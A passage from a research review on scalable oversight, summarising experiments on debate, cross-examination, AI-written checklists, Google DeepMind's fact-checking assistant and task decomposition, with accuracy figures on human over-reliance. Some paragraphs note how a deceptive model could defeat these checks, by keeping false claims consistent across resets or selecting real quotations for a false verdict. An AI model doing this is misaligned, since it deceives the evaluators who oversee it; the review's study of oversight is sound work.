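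Carro and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether evaluators should discuss a case, one of the questions in the AI Security Institute's agenda. In one condition, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read the debate, then barely changed, to 62.2%, after they discussed it with one another. Combining people's separate answers by vote helped more than discussion. Votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

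People's existing beliefs may affect how much debate helps them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate worked better overall, but mainly for judges with mainstream views. Sceptical judges, who were the most likely to need correcting, improved from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, but the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

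Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates did not make judges more accurate on QuALITY questions. In a later experiment, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that was hidden from the judge. A quotation from such a text gives the judge stronger evidence than how well each side argues. When debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

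One argument may also be stronger than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for the side they already favour. If that also holds for human readers, a model that is wrong will write its better argument for the wrong answer, so reading both arguments will help evaluators least when they most need help. Google DeepMind has also tried contrasting AI outputs in fact-checking, where people can look for outside evidence.

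### Why looking for contradictions may stop working

Recchia and colleagues read the conversations that led to the 72 correct answers in the 192-person experiment to find out how people had overcome the model's errors.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person found contradictions, or worked out the answer by probing in different ways | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the chat | 20 |
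| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The person already knew the answer | 1 |
| The person broke the rules and asked an outside source | 1 |

Questioning therefore exposed or overcame the model's error in at most 40 of 192 cases, or about 21%. In the 20 cases where the model changed its answer, people could be right simply by agreeing with it.

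Looking for contradictions works when a model is unsure and gives different answers in different conversations. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and an evaluator asks it the same question in two fresh conversations. The model repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. If the two answers match, the chance that the first is right rises from 75% to about 83%. If they differ, it falls to about 27%, so the evaluator has good reason to look further.

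Now suppose a different model has learned a falsehood and always repeats it. Two matching answers then give the evaluator almost no information, because the chance that the model is right stays at about 74%. An evaluator who is still reassured by agreement will become more confident in the model's errors. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example if the model's training data contained the same mistake many times.

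A deceptive model could choose claims that are consistent with each other. Resetting the conversation would not prevent this if the model could work out the same false story each time. Recchia and colleagues warn that simply looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model, and that methods that work on current models may fail on more advanced ones.

The consultancy results from Carro and colleagues give some idea of what happens when people question a model committed to one side. Claude defended its assigned claim whether or not it was true, and people who questioned it became no more accurate. However, the conversations were short and participants could not compare separate copies of the model, so this wasn't a test of cross-examination with resets.

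People can also miss contradictions in the model's answers. Bowman and colleagues published a conversation to illustrate how the model could mislead someone. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. After one reset, the model said that leaders who let people do as they liked got the least work out of them, but after another it said that authoritarian leaders were the least effective. The participant did not ask about the contradiction and still followed the model's overall direction, choosing democratic leadership.

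The most effective questioning in the 192-person experiment may not have involved much evaluation. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. Without this help, GPT-3.5 answered 75% of them correctly. They promised half the participants a £6 bonus if the imitation raised accuracy by at least 10 points, but the promise did not significantly affect how well people did. Nobody reached that target, though one person came close, with 84.9% accuracy.

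This person had unusually long conversations with the model, which seem to have led it to reconsider its answers. Recchia and colleagues compare this to prompting a model to reason step by step, which improves the answer without giving the evaluator a better way to judge it. Many newer models already reason at length before they reply, so evaluators may gain less by prompting them to do so.

A more reliable approach is to ask for something the evaluator can check without trusting the model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. Asking a model to clarify its reasoning can help people decide what to check next, but it doesn't meet this standard.

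Their example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule contains any conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random and compares them with fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one, checking ten of them at random will find the problem half the time. The model can't improve those odds by being more persuasive, because it doesn't choose the requirements or the records.

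More checks catch more errors, but they also give an evaluator more chances to reject a correct schedule by mistake. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks and makes ten checks per schedule, they will reject about 18% of correct schedules. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc therefore include human mistakes in their calculations and work out how many checks keep both kinds of error acceptably low.

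The QuALITY participants did something similar when they asked for a quotation and searched the story for it. They would not find an invented quotation, however confidently the model presented it, but a real one could still be irrelevant or misleading. Legal and medical questions are harder to check this way because the evaluator has to find a trustworthy source and understand it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc have tested their approach only in simulations where a second AI model played the evaluator, so it isn't known how reliably people could carry out the checks.

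## Giving evaluators a list of points to check

People who don't know a subject may not know which of an AI's claims to look up. An AI can write them a list of points to check for each answer in seconds. Recchia and colleagues tested such lists in their second experiment, with the 106 freelancers. This is probably the most direct test of structured guidance so far, because everyone judged the same AI answers and a random subset received the lists.

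Unlike the participants in the first experiment, the freelancers could search the web, so they had a better chance of finding evidence the model hadn't written.

### How the experiment worked

The freelancers came from Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, and had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. GPT-4 correctly answered nine of the twelve questions in each subject. The researchers reworded the legal and medical questions so that people couldn't find the originals online, and experts checked that each still had a clear answer.

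Participants knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a probability for each option at the start, after reading the answer and its reasoning, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. The online research resembles how many people check AI in everyday life. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

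Half of the freelancers also saw six research questions below GPT-4's answer. To produce them, Recchia and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original question and its answer, warned it that the answer might be false or overlook something, and asked for six questions that a person could research online. Each question had to help decide between the two options and come with a priority rating and a reason for that rating. The researchers told the freelancers to take the list seriously and follow up on any points that seemed useful.

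### A list for a translation question

One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed by one word, *klaku* in A and *krixa* in B. GPT-4 chose A because it translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream". The table paraphrases GPT-4's list. The last column, which participants did not see, gives an assessment of each point.

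| Priority | Point to check | Could it help decide between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| High | What *klaku* means | Yes |
| High | What *krixa* means | Yes |
| Medium | Whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" | No, both options contain them |
| Medium | Whether the surrounding phrase means "can only" | No, both options contain it |
| Low | Whether Lojban has a better way to say this | No, the choice is only between A and B |
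| Low | Whether any nuance or idiom affects the translation | Perhaps |

At least three of the six points were no help in choosing an option. Someone who looked up the two medium-priority points might find that GPT-4 was right about both and trust its answer more, even though both findings fit option B equally well.

The two high-priority points were good, but looking them up was harder than it sounds. A screen recording shows one participant searching for both words and finding a dictionary entry that defined *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. A beginner could easily take "cries out" as support for option B. This participant's log contains another 220 steps of browsing and reading. Recchia and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4 was right on this question, although the dictionary entry seems to support its choice.

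### What the lists changed

| Participants | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without the list | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

People who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, and neither group did better than that. The overall difference between the groups could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the lists are unlikely to have raised overall accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

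The probabilities people gave are less favourable to the lists. Doing research multiplied the odds people gave to the right answer by about 2.2 without a list, but only by about 1.8 with one. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer equally, and they did not differ significantly in how many of its errors they caught (q0). When GPT-4 was right, people with a list moved towards its answer less. The lists therefore seem to have reduced people's confidence in right answers without making them more suspicious of wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.028).

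The narrow spread of scores also suggests that people often deferred to GPT-4. Among people without a list, the standard deviation was only about 4 points, or two questions out of 48. If each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The scores were probably so similar because most people gave the same answers, as they would if they usually followed GPT-4.

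The scores of the ten people who worked without AI had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of the 106. If the ten had been no different from the rest, there would be less than a 1% chance that they included both top scorers. Seeing GPT-4's answer may therefore have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. However, people were not randomly assigned to this group, and patterns like this are easier to find when looking through results after the fact.

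Recchia and colleagues tried to teach a newer model, GPT-4o, the top scorers' skill by training it on 72 records of their searches. The model learned to generate imitations of these records, but this did not make its answers more accurate.

### Pay and instructions

The researchers changed the instructions and pay after the first wave because they saw problems with both. People in the first wave earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right, and another $100 if they wrote short explanations. Anyone who reached a conclusion early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes verifying claims in the AI's answer.

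In the second wave, people could stop when more research seemed pointless. They could also continue past 20 minutes, though few did. The explanations became compulsory, and people earned an extra $20 for reading the instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer on 45 questions.

The bonus may have encouraged everyone to research more carefully, which could have hidden any harm from the lists. But it was a weak incentive to look for errors. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have earned about $500 in bonuses, and catching four of its twelve errors would have added only $60, for a job that involved about 16 hours of research. Holstein and colleagues describe this problem, in which deference is rewarded almost as well as thinking.

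The effect may not have differed between the waves. A significant result in one and not in the other doesn't show that the effect changed, and a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference. The researchers also did not assign people to waves at random.

### Why confidence in wrong answers rose

People in both groups became more confident after web research, even in wrong answers. This also happened in the second wave, when a wrong answer could cost people a bonus. Recchia and colleagues read participants' explanations and found that people often became more confident when their research did not contradict the AI. One person who had used the whole list reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and considered giving the answer, which was wrong, a probability of 100%.

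Finding no errors in an answer justifies more confidence when the search would have caught more of them. For a rough calculation, suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, a layperson's search would expose one in five of its errors, an expert's would expose four in five, and neither would cast doubt on a right answer. A layperson who finds nothing should then become about 79% confident in the answer, up from 75%, while an expert should become about 94% confident. A layperson who becomes as confident as the expert is therefore far too confident.

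Wrong answers also contain true statements. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Suppose a legal answer has 13 sentences and only one is false, but the conclusion depends on it. Someone who checks three sentences at random will miss the false one 77% of the time, and the three true sentences they find will give them reason to trust the answer.

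Other interventions have had similar effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 experiment that tested three ways to help people rely on language models appropriately. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but in some conditions people became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

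Confidence can still be a useful signal. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people to judge news headlines and found that more confident judgements were more likely to be right, although people with more confidence in their abilities in general were more often wrong. The freelancers' confidence was also informative, since it rose more when GPT-4 was right. An organisation could use reviewers' confidence to decide which answers to recheck first, but shouldn't assume that an answer is safe because a reviewer became surer of it.

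### Why the lists may not have helped

The simplest explanation is that the lists were poor. For each of the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged which of the six points were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a helpful direction. The experts did not see the priority ratings.

| Subject | Helpful points, whole list | Helpful points, high priority only |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 6 of 18 | 5 of 10 |
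| Evidence law | 8 of 18 | 5 of 8 |
| Lojban | 4 of 18 | 3 of 12 |
| Surgery | 10 of 18 | 9 of 13 |
| Total | 28 of 72 | 22 of 43 |

Only 39% of the points were helpful, and fewer than half were helpful on six of the twelve questions. But about half of the high-priority points were helpful, compared with about a fifth of the others, and every list included at least one helpful high-priority point. Poor lists could therefore explain a small benefit, but the lack of any benefit is more surprising.

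Part of the explanation may be that people need time and skill to answer even a good question. With six points and 20 minutes, they had just over three minutes for each, and many of the points would have taken much longer to research. Reading the right page about hearsay also doesn't help someone who can't apply it to the case. Recchia and colleagues add that a list may increase mental load and lead people to work through it mechanically instead of thinking about the AI's answer.

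Another explanation is that GPT-4 was checking its own work. If it misunderstood a rule of evidence, it might not produce a question about that rule. Recchia and colleagues cite a study in which models often failed to find counterexamples to subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve themselves.

A good check could prove an answer wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tests language models with a puzzle from human psychology that depends on this skill. The solver sees three numbers and has to discover the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess that the rule is "even numbers in increasing order" and try 8, 10, 12. That triple would fit, but it would also fit the rule "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would tell the two rules apart. Similarly, checking the two medium-priority points in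 the Lojban list would give the same results whichever option was right.

Help written by a model can also make people trust that model more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people missed more wrong answers when they had a model's explanations, and that passages retrieved from the source document were a better compromise between speed and accuracy. But these studies tested explanations rather than lists, and the lists did not increase the freelancers' reliance on GPT-4's wrong answers. To find out whether it matters who writes the lists, researchers would need to give a third group lists written by an expert or a different model.

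People without lists became just as confident in GPT-4's errors as people with them. The lists might still have steered research towards confirming its answer, but this doesn't appear to be the main reason for that confidence. A low priority rating could also have given people a reason not to check a point.

A related experiment suggests this can happen. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight medical questions after reading a model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning did less fact-checking of their own, such as searching the web or opening links, and showed no reliable gain in accuracy.

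Evaluators also had room to improve on GPT-4's 75% accuracy. Someone who accepted all of its right answers and caught four of its twelve errors would have scored 83%, and two of the people without AI scored higher than that. Each additional error caught adds only 2 points to overall accuracy, but the groups did not differ significantly in q0 either.

### Checklists written by people

Recchia and colleagues say that their results cover only the simple procedures and settings they tested. In the experiment, lists written by GPT-4 did not help laypeople judge its answers to hard two-option questions, but this doesn't show that checklists written by people fail.

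A hospital's checklist could draw on errors that its staff have seen, including ones the model wouldn't flag. Reviewers would usually know the subject, and they could learn to apply the list well by using it many times. But a general checklist can't point to the doubtful claim in a particular answer, and an item that almost every answer passes could still reassure people too much.

No randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether a human-written checklist helps people find errors in AI output. The closest study is *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, which plans for doctors to review discharge documents that AI has written for patients. For each document, the treating doctor completes a form with seven categories of error, including factual errors, omissions, unsupported content, unclear language and contradictions. This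 should show what kinds of errors doctors notice. But every doctor uses the form, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed fewer errors without it.

Evidence from related tasks doesn't settle whether checklists help people evaluate AI outputs. *A Comparative Study on ChatGPT and Checklist as Support Tools* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a simple checklist helped students learn to test software, but those students were writing tests, not reviewing an AI's work. For AI judges, a checklist can add demands that the user never made. In an example from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, the user asked only which programming language a piece of code was in. The checklist also included questions about whether the response recognised particular features of the code, and the AI judge agreed less with human ratings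 when it used the checklist.

A medical trial shows how researchers could test a checklist properly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomly assigned 72 doctors to review six cases with or without a nudge meant to reduce automation bias. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases. Replacing the nudge with a checklist would let researchers measure the checklist's effect on both q0 and q1.

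Such a trial should also ask doctors what they think is wrong with each recommendation they reject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that most oversight studies check only whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they find the real flaw. Their datasets include AI answers on law, surgery and Lojban in which experts have marked the errors sentence by sentence. With such data, researchers could tell whether a checklist helped people find the false sentence or just made them reject more answers.

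## Google DeepMind's tests of a fact-checking assistant

GPT-4 listed what the freelancers should look up, and they did the searching themselves. An AI can also do the searching and show people what it finds, with or without its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence in that verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these to show.

Raters had to decide whether a single sentence from a chatbot's reply was accurate. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that this task was chosen because false statements are a real safety problem, people already find them hard to catch, and the right answer is easier to establish for a fact than for a preference. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from four leading developers still made unsupported claims, at rates between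 6.5% and 19.2%.

### The raters and the assistant

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the reference answer. The raters in the experiments were workers recruited online through Prolific, and they could search the web. The design is a form of sandwiching, with the trained fact-checkers as the experts.

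The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps. In one example, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it:

1. split the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what people need each day
2. searched the web for evidence for and against each claim
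3. selected quotations, such as one giving 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g and another giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg
4. explained whether the quotations supported each claim
5. gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim was

Each quotation had to match the text of a search result word for word, so raters could trust that it was real, though it might still be irrelevant or come from a poor source.

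### Sending doubtful sentences to people

To measure the assistant's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left an average of about 33 runs. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of remaining runs that reached it as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs ended in "accurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

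If confidence was 62% or lower, the final answer was the majority vote of the human raters. Otherwise, it was the AI's answer. This rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One rater without AI | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters without AI | 84.7% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |

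On the 280 doubtful sentences, which made up 15% of the total, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's answers for these sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.012). People did not see the AI's work at this stage.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. When they later collected new ratings, the best thresholds were between 62% and 75%, which suggests that the original choice did not work only by chance, at least for this set of sentences.

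A bigger weakness is that routing by confidence misses errors the AI makes with high confidence. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors and that about 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences. People never reviewed the other 125 or so. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This was true of the assistant, but routing may not work as well elsewhere. In later tests on eight datasets, Shi and colleagues found that routed answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the human and AI answers.

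### Nine ways to show the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the assistant could help people with the sentences where its confidence was low. The answer wasn't obvious, since people were already better than the AI on these.

The researchers split raters into ten groups averaging 72 people, and each rater judged about 36 sentences. One group had no assistance, and each of the others saw a different display. The results below cover only the 280 doubtful sentences.

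The search results consisted of the assistant's queries, with links and short extracts. The evidence consisted of quotations the assistant had selected, and raters always saw it with the search results. The reasoning was the assistant's explanation of each claim, and the confidence was a percentage with a label such as "low". In the last display, raters saw two complete fact-checks, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

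| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | AI wrong (q0) | AI right (q1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | about 64% | about 71% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning | about 69–71% | about 53–57% | about 78–83% |
| Verdict only | about 69–71% | about 53–57% | about 78–83% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 53% | about 78% |
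| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | about 44% | 86% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | about 46% | 84% |
| Two contrasting fact-checks | 64.9% | about 58% | about 69% |

Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the study's regression results. A chart caption gives the accuracy without assistance as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the q0 and q1 values. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the assistant's verdict on the sentence, whether or not the raters saw that verdict.

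The clearest result is that, on sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw its verdict together with evidence and reasoning did much worse than raters with no assistance, whether or not they also saw its confidence (p < 0.001 in both cases). Their q0 fell below 50%, which is worse than random guessing, even though both the instructions and the display warned them that the assistant could be wrong.

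A verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.042). The drop in q0 for a verdict alone narrowly missed significance, so the result does not show that a bare verdict is safe.

Only the display of evidence without reasoning or a verdict significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). It raised q1 by 8 points. The 2.5-point increase in q0 over no assistance could be due to chance.

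This benefit is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, and if none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as 19%. Evidence alone was significantly better than only two of the other displays, the one with a verdict and confidence and the one with two contrasting fact-checks.

### Why a verdict can cancel the value of evidence

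Because there were only two possible answers, the table also shows roughly how often raters agreed with the assistant's verdict. Compared with no assistance, seeing the evidence, reasoning and verdict raised agreement by about 15 points when the AI was right and about 17 points when it was wrong. This display made raters more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was right. Showing only the evidence raised agreement when the AI was right and slightly lowered it when the AI was wrong.

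One likely reason is that a verdict with a fluent explanation lets raters stop checking early. Raters who see only quotations have to work out what they imply, which Jain and colleagues compare to a cognitive forcing step that makes people think before they see an answer. Raters who saw evidence also took longer over each sentence than those without help, possibly because they opened the linked pages.

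The assistant may also have reached some wrong verdicts from sound evidence. If it found the right page but misread it, a person who saw the quotation could still reach the right answer. The study classified sentences only by the final verdict, so it can't show what happens when the evidence is misleading. This is a serious gap for oversight, because a deceptive assistant could select real quotations that support a false conclusion.

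The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised q1 by about 7 points and lowered q0 by about 20. If these effects held elsewhere, the fuller display would give higher overall accuracy when the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Some fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI was more accurate than people with any kind of assistance, so there was little reason to ask people for the final answer.

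An earlier experiment found much the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people in five groups of 16 judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What people saw | AI wrong (q0) | AI right (q1) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 49% | 61% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 54% | 79% |
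| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 35% | 87% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 43% | 87% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 56% | 73% |

Adding the passages to ChatGPT's explanation did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so making evidence available isn't enough if people also see a conclusion. However, people took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%. The explanation did harm only in q0.

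A more recent study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), is a partial counterexample. In it, 208 people decided, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI's prediction or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and certainty and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

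When the AI was wrong, people used its prediction 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of its uncertainty and 36% with neither. These differences were not significant. Evidence was the information people most often said they had used, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them.

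Easy access to the evidence may therefore make explanations less risky. Still, people with explanations were less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of people without them). The experiment doesn't contradict the case for hiding verdicts, because every group saw a verdict and choosing "do more research" isn't the same as finding the right answer.

### Why contrasting outputs seemed to soften the effect

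In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters two opposing fact-checks removed most of their over-reliance on the AI. The two fact-checks gave opposite verdicts, so raters could not simply copy the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, these raters were right about 58% of the time, compared with about 44% for raters who saw a single fact-check with a verdict.

But they also lost the benefit of a correct verdict. When the AI was right, their accuracy was about 69%, compared with 86% with a single fact-check. Both figures are close to those for raters with no assistance. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the material, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display.

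The contrast may also have been poor because the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for a given side. They took its 50 runs and showed the best-scoring one for each verdict. A system trained to make the strongest case for each answer might have been more useful, but it might also have made the wrong answer more convincing.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw both arguments did better than people who saw only the claim, so they were evidently using what they read. Of the reasons they gave in their written comments, 42% were about which argument was stronger. Another 27% were that both arguments reached the same answer, although the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for opposite ones. This was a useful clue that ChatGPT couldn't make a good case for the other side.

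However, ChatGPT could often write a convincing case for a false claim. When arguing for one such claim, it stated that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, and some people believed it, although he ranked fifth.

Compared with a single explanation, the two arguments raised evaluators' accuracy by 21 points on claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on claims ChatGPT got right. Because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, overall accuracy fell by about 6 points. These changes would have raised overall accuracy only if ChatGPT had been right on less than 60% of the claims.

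### Practised and better-paid raters

The researchers later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. An average of 471 people took part in each condition and judged 28 sentences apiece. Without assistance, individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%.

| Who decided the doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
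|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Practised raters without assistance | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Practised raters with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still helped, but evidence no longer made a significant difference. The display that included everything now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

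Practised raters may have found good evidence themselves, in which case the assistant's searches would have added little, while its verdicts could still mislead them. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to more or less practice, and less able raters may have stopped taking part, which would also have raised the average. Either way, a single short session would not have shown that the benefit could disappear.

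This result also casts doubt on the study's most impressive figure. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters decided the doubtful sentences, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters (p = 0.001). But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave and the assisted ones from a later wave open to people who had already taken part, so practice may have contributed, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Individually, those assisted raters were right 75.1% of the time on the doubtful sentences, barely more than the 74.1% that practised raters later achieved without assistance. The comparison within the final wave, 90.5% against 90.3%, is fairer.

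A bonus for accuracy had a similar effect to practice, but a weaker one. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters without assistance, the bonus raised q0 from 61% to 67%, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). Their overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw evidence scored 72.4%, not significantly more than those without assistance.

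The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were still right only about 40% of the time when the AI was wrong. This is surprising if people defer to AI mainly to save effort, as Holstein and colleagues argue, because the bonus should then have made them think more. Deferring was also a poor way to win the bonus, since the AI was right much less than 80% of the time on these sentences, but the raters didn't know that. They may have been trying hard and found the assistant's reasoning persuasive.

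### Older models and scarcer reference answers

All these experiments used one set of sentences and one kind of judgement. Factual sentences suit an evidence display unusually well, because a web page often settles the question and a quotation is quick to read. It is less clear what the assistant should show someone who is judging whether an AI agent is deceptive or whether a moral argument is sound. Shi and colleagues call evidence-focused assistance a promising starting point for safety tasks, but they did not test it on them.

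Much stronger models have also replaced the chatbot and the assistant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) extended this work to other kinds of questions. It left one set of factual questions out of its routing experiments because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly. As models improve, people will be better than the AI on fewer sentences, and the best threshold and display could change.

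Jain and colleagues expect this research to get harder because expert reference answers will be harder to obtain. If experts can no longer judge better than the AI, a disagreement between an expert and the AI doesn't show which one made the mistake, and researchers can't measure q0. In some areas, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to get reference answers.

Specialised fact-checking shows signs of this too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five test claims were false or unsupported, so the specialists must have missed between about a quarter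 and a half of the false or unsupported ones.

Huang and colleagues then had specialists review disagreements between an AI checker and the existing labels instead. The checker had to submit its evidence whenever it disagreed with a label, and a specialist decided whether to change it. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. This may be a practical way to get better reference answers. But a specialist who sees the AI's verdict and reasoning could over-rely on them, as the DeepMind raters did. Nobody reviews a label when the AI agrees with it, so a mistake shared by the specialist and the AI will stay in the answer key, and raters who catch it in a later experiment will be marked wrong.

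## Showing candidate answers or splitting the task into smaller questions

Google DeepMind's raters had to judge each sentence as a whole, whatever the assistant showed them. Two other kinds of help change the question evaluators answer. An AI can offer several candidate answers to choose from, instead of one suggestion to accept or reject. Or it can split the task into smaller questions, called subtasks, and ask the evaluator to answer the ones the AI is unsure about. Researchers call this decomposition.

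In the largest test so far, people caught fewer of the AI's errors when they saw a list of candidate answers, or when the task was split into smaller questions, than when they had no help. Either design might be expected to work, because a list reminds people that the AI's top answer may be wrong, and a small question should be easier to check than a big one.

### Where decomposition came from

Decomposition began as a way to train AI systems on tasks that nobody can judge directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for tasks that an expert can split up but can't solve, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The expert breaks a question into easier ones, the current model answers them, and the next version of the model trains on the combined answer. They tested the method only on simple algorithmic problems, where models learned almost as quickly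 as models trained on the correct answers.

The method is based on factored cognition, the idea that a group of people can do complex thinking even if each person handles only a small piece and knows little about the rest.

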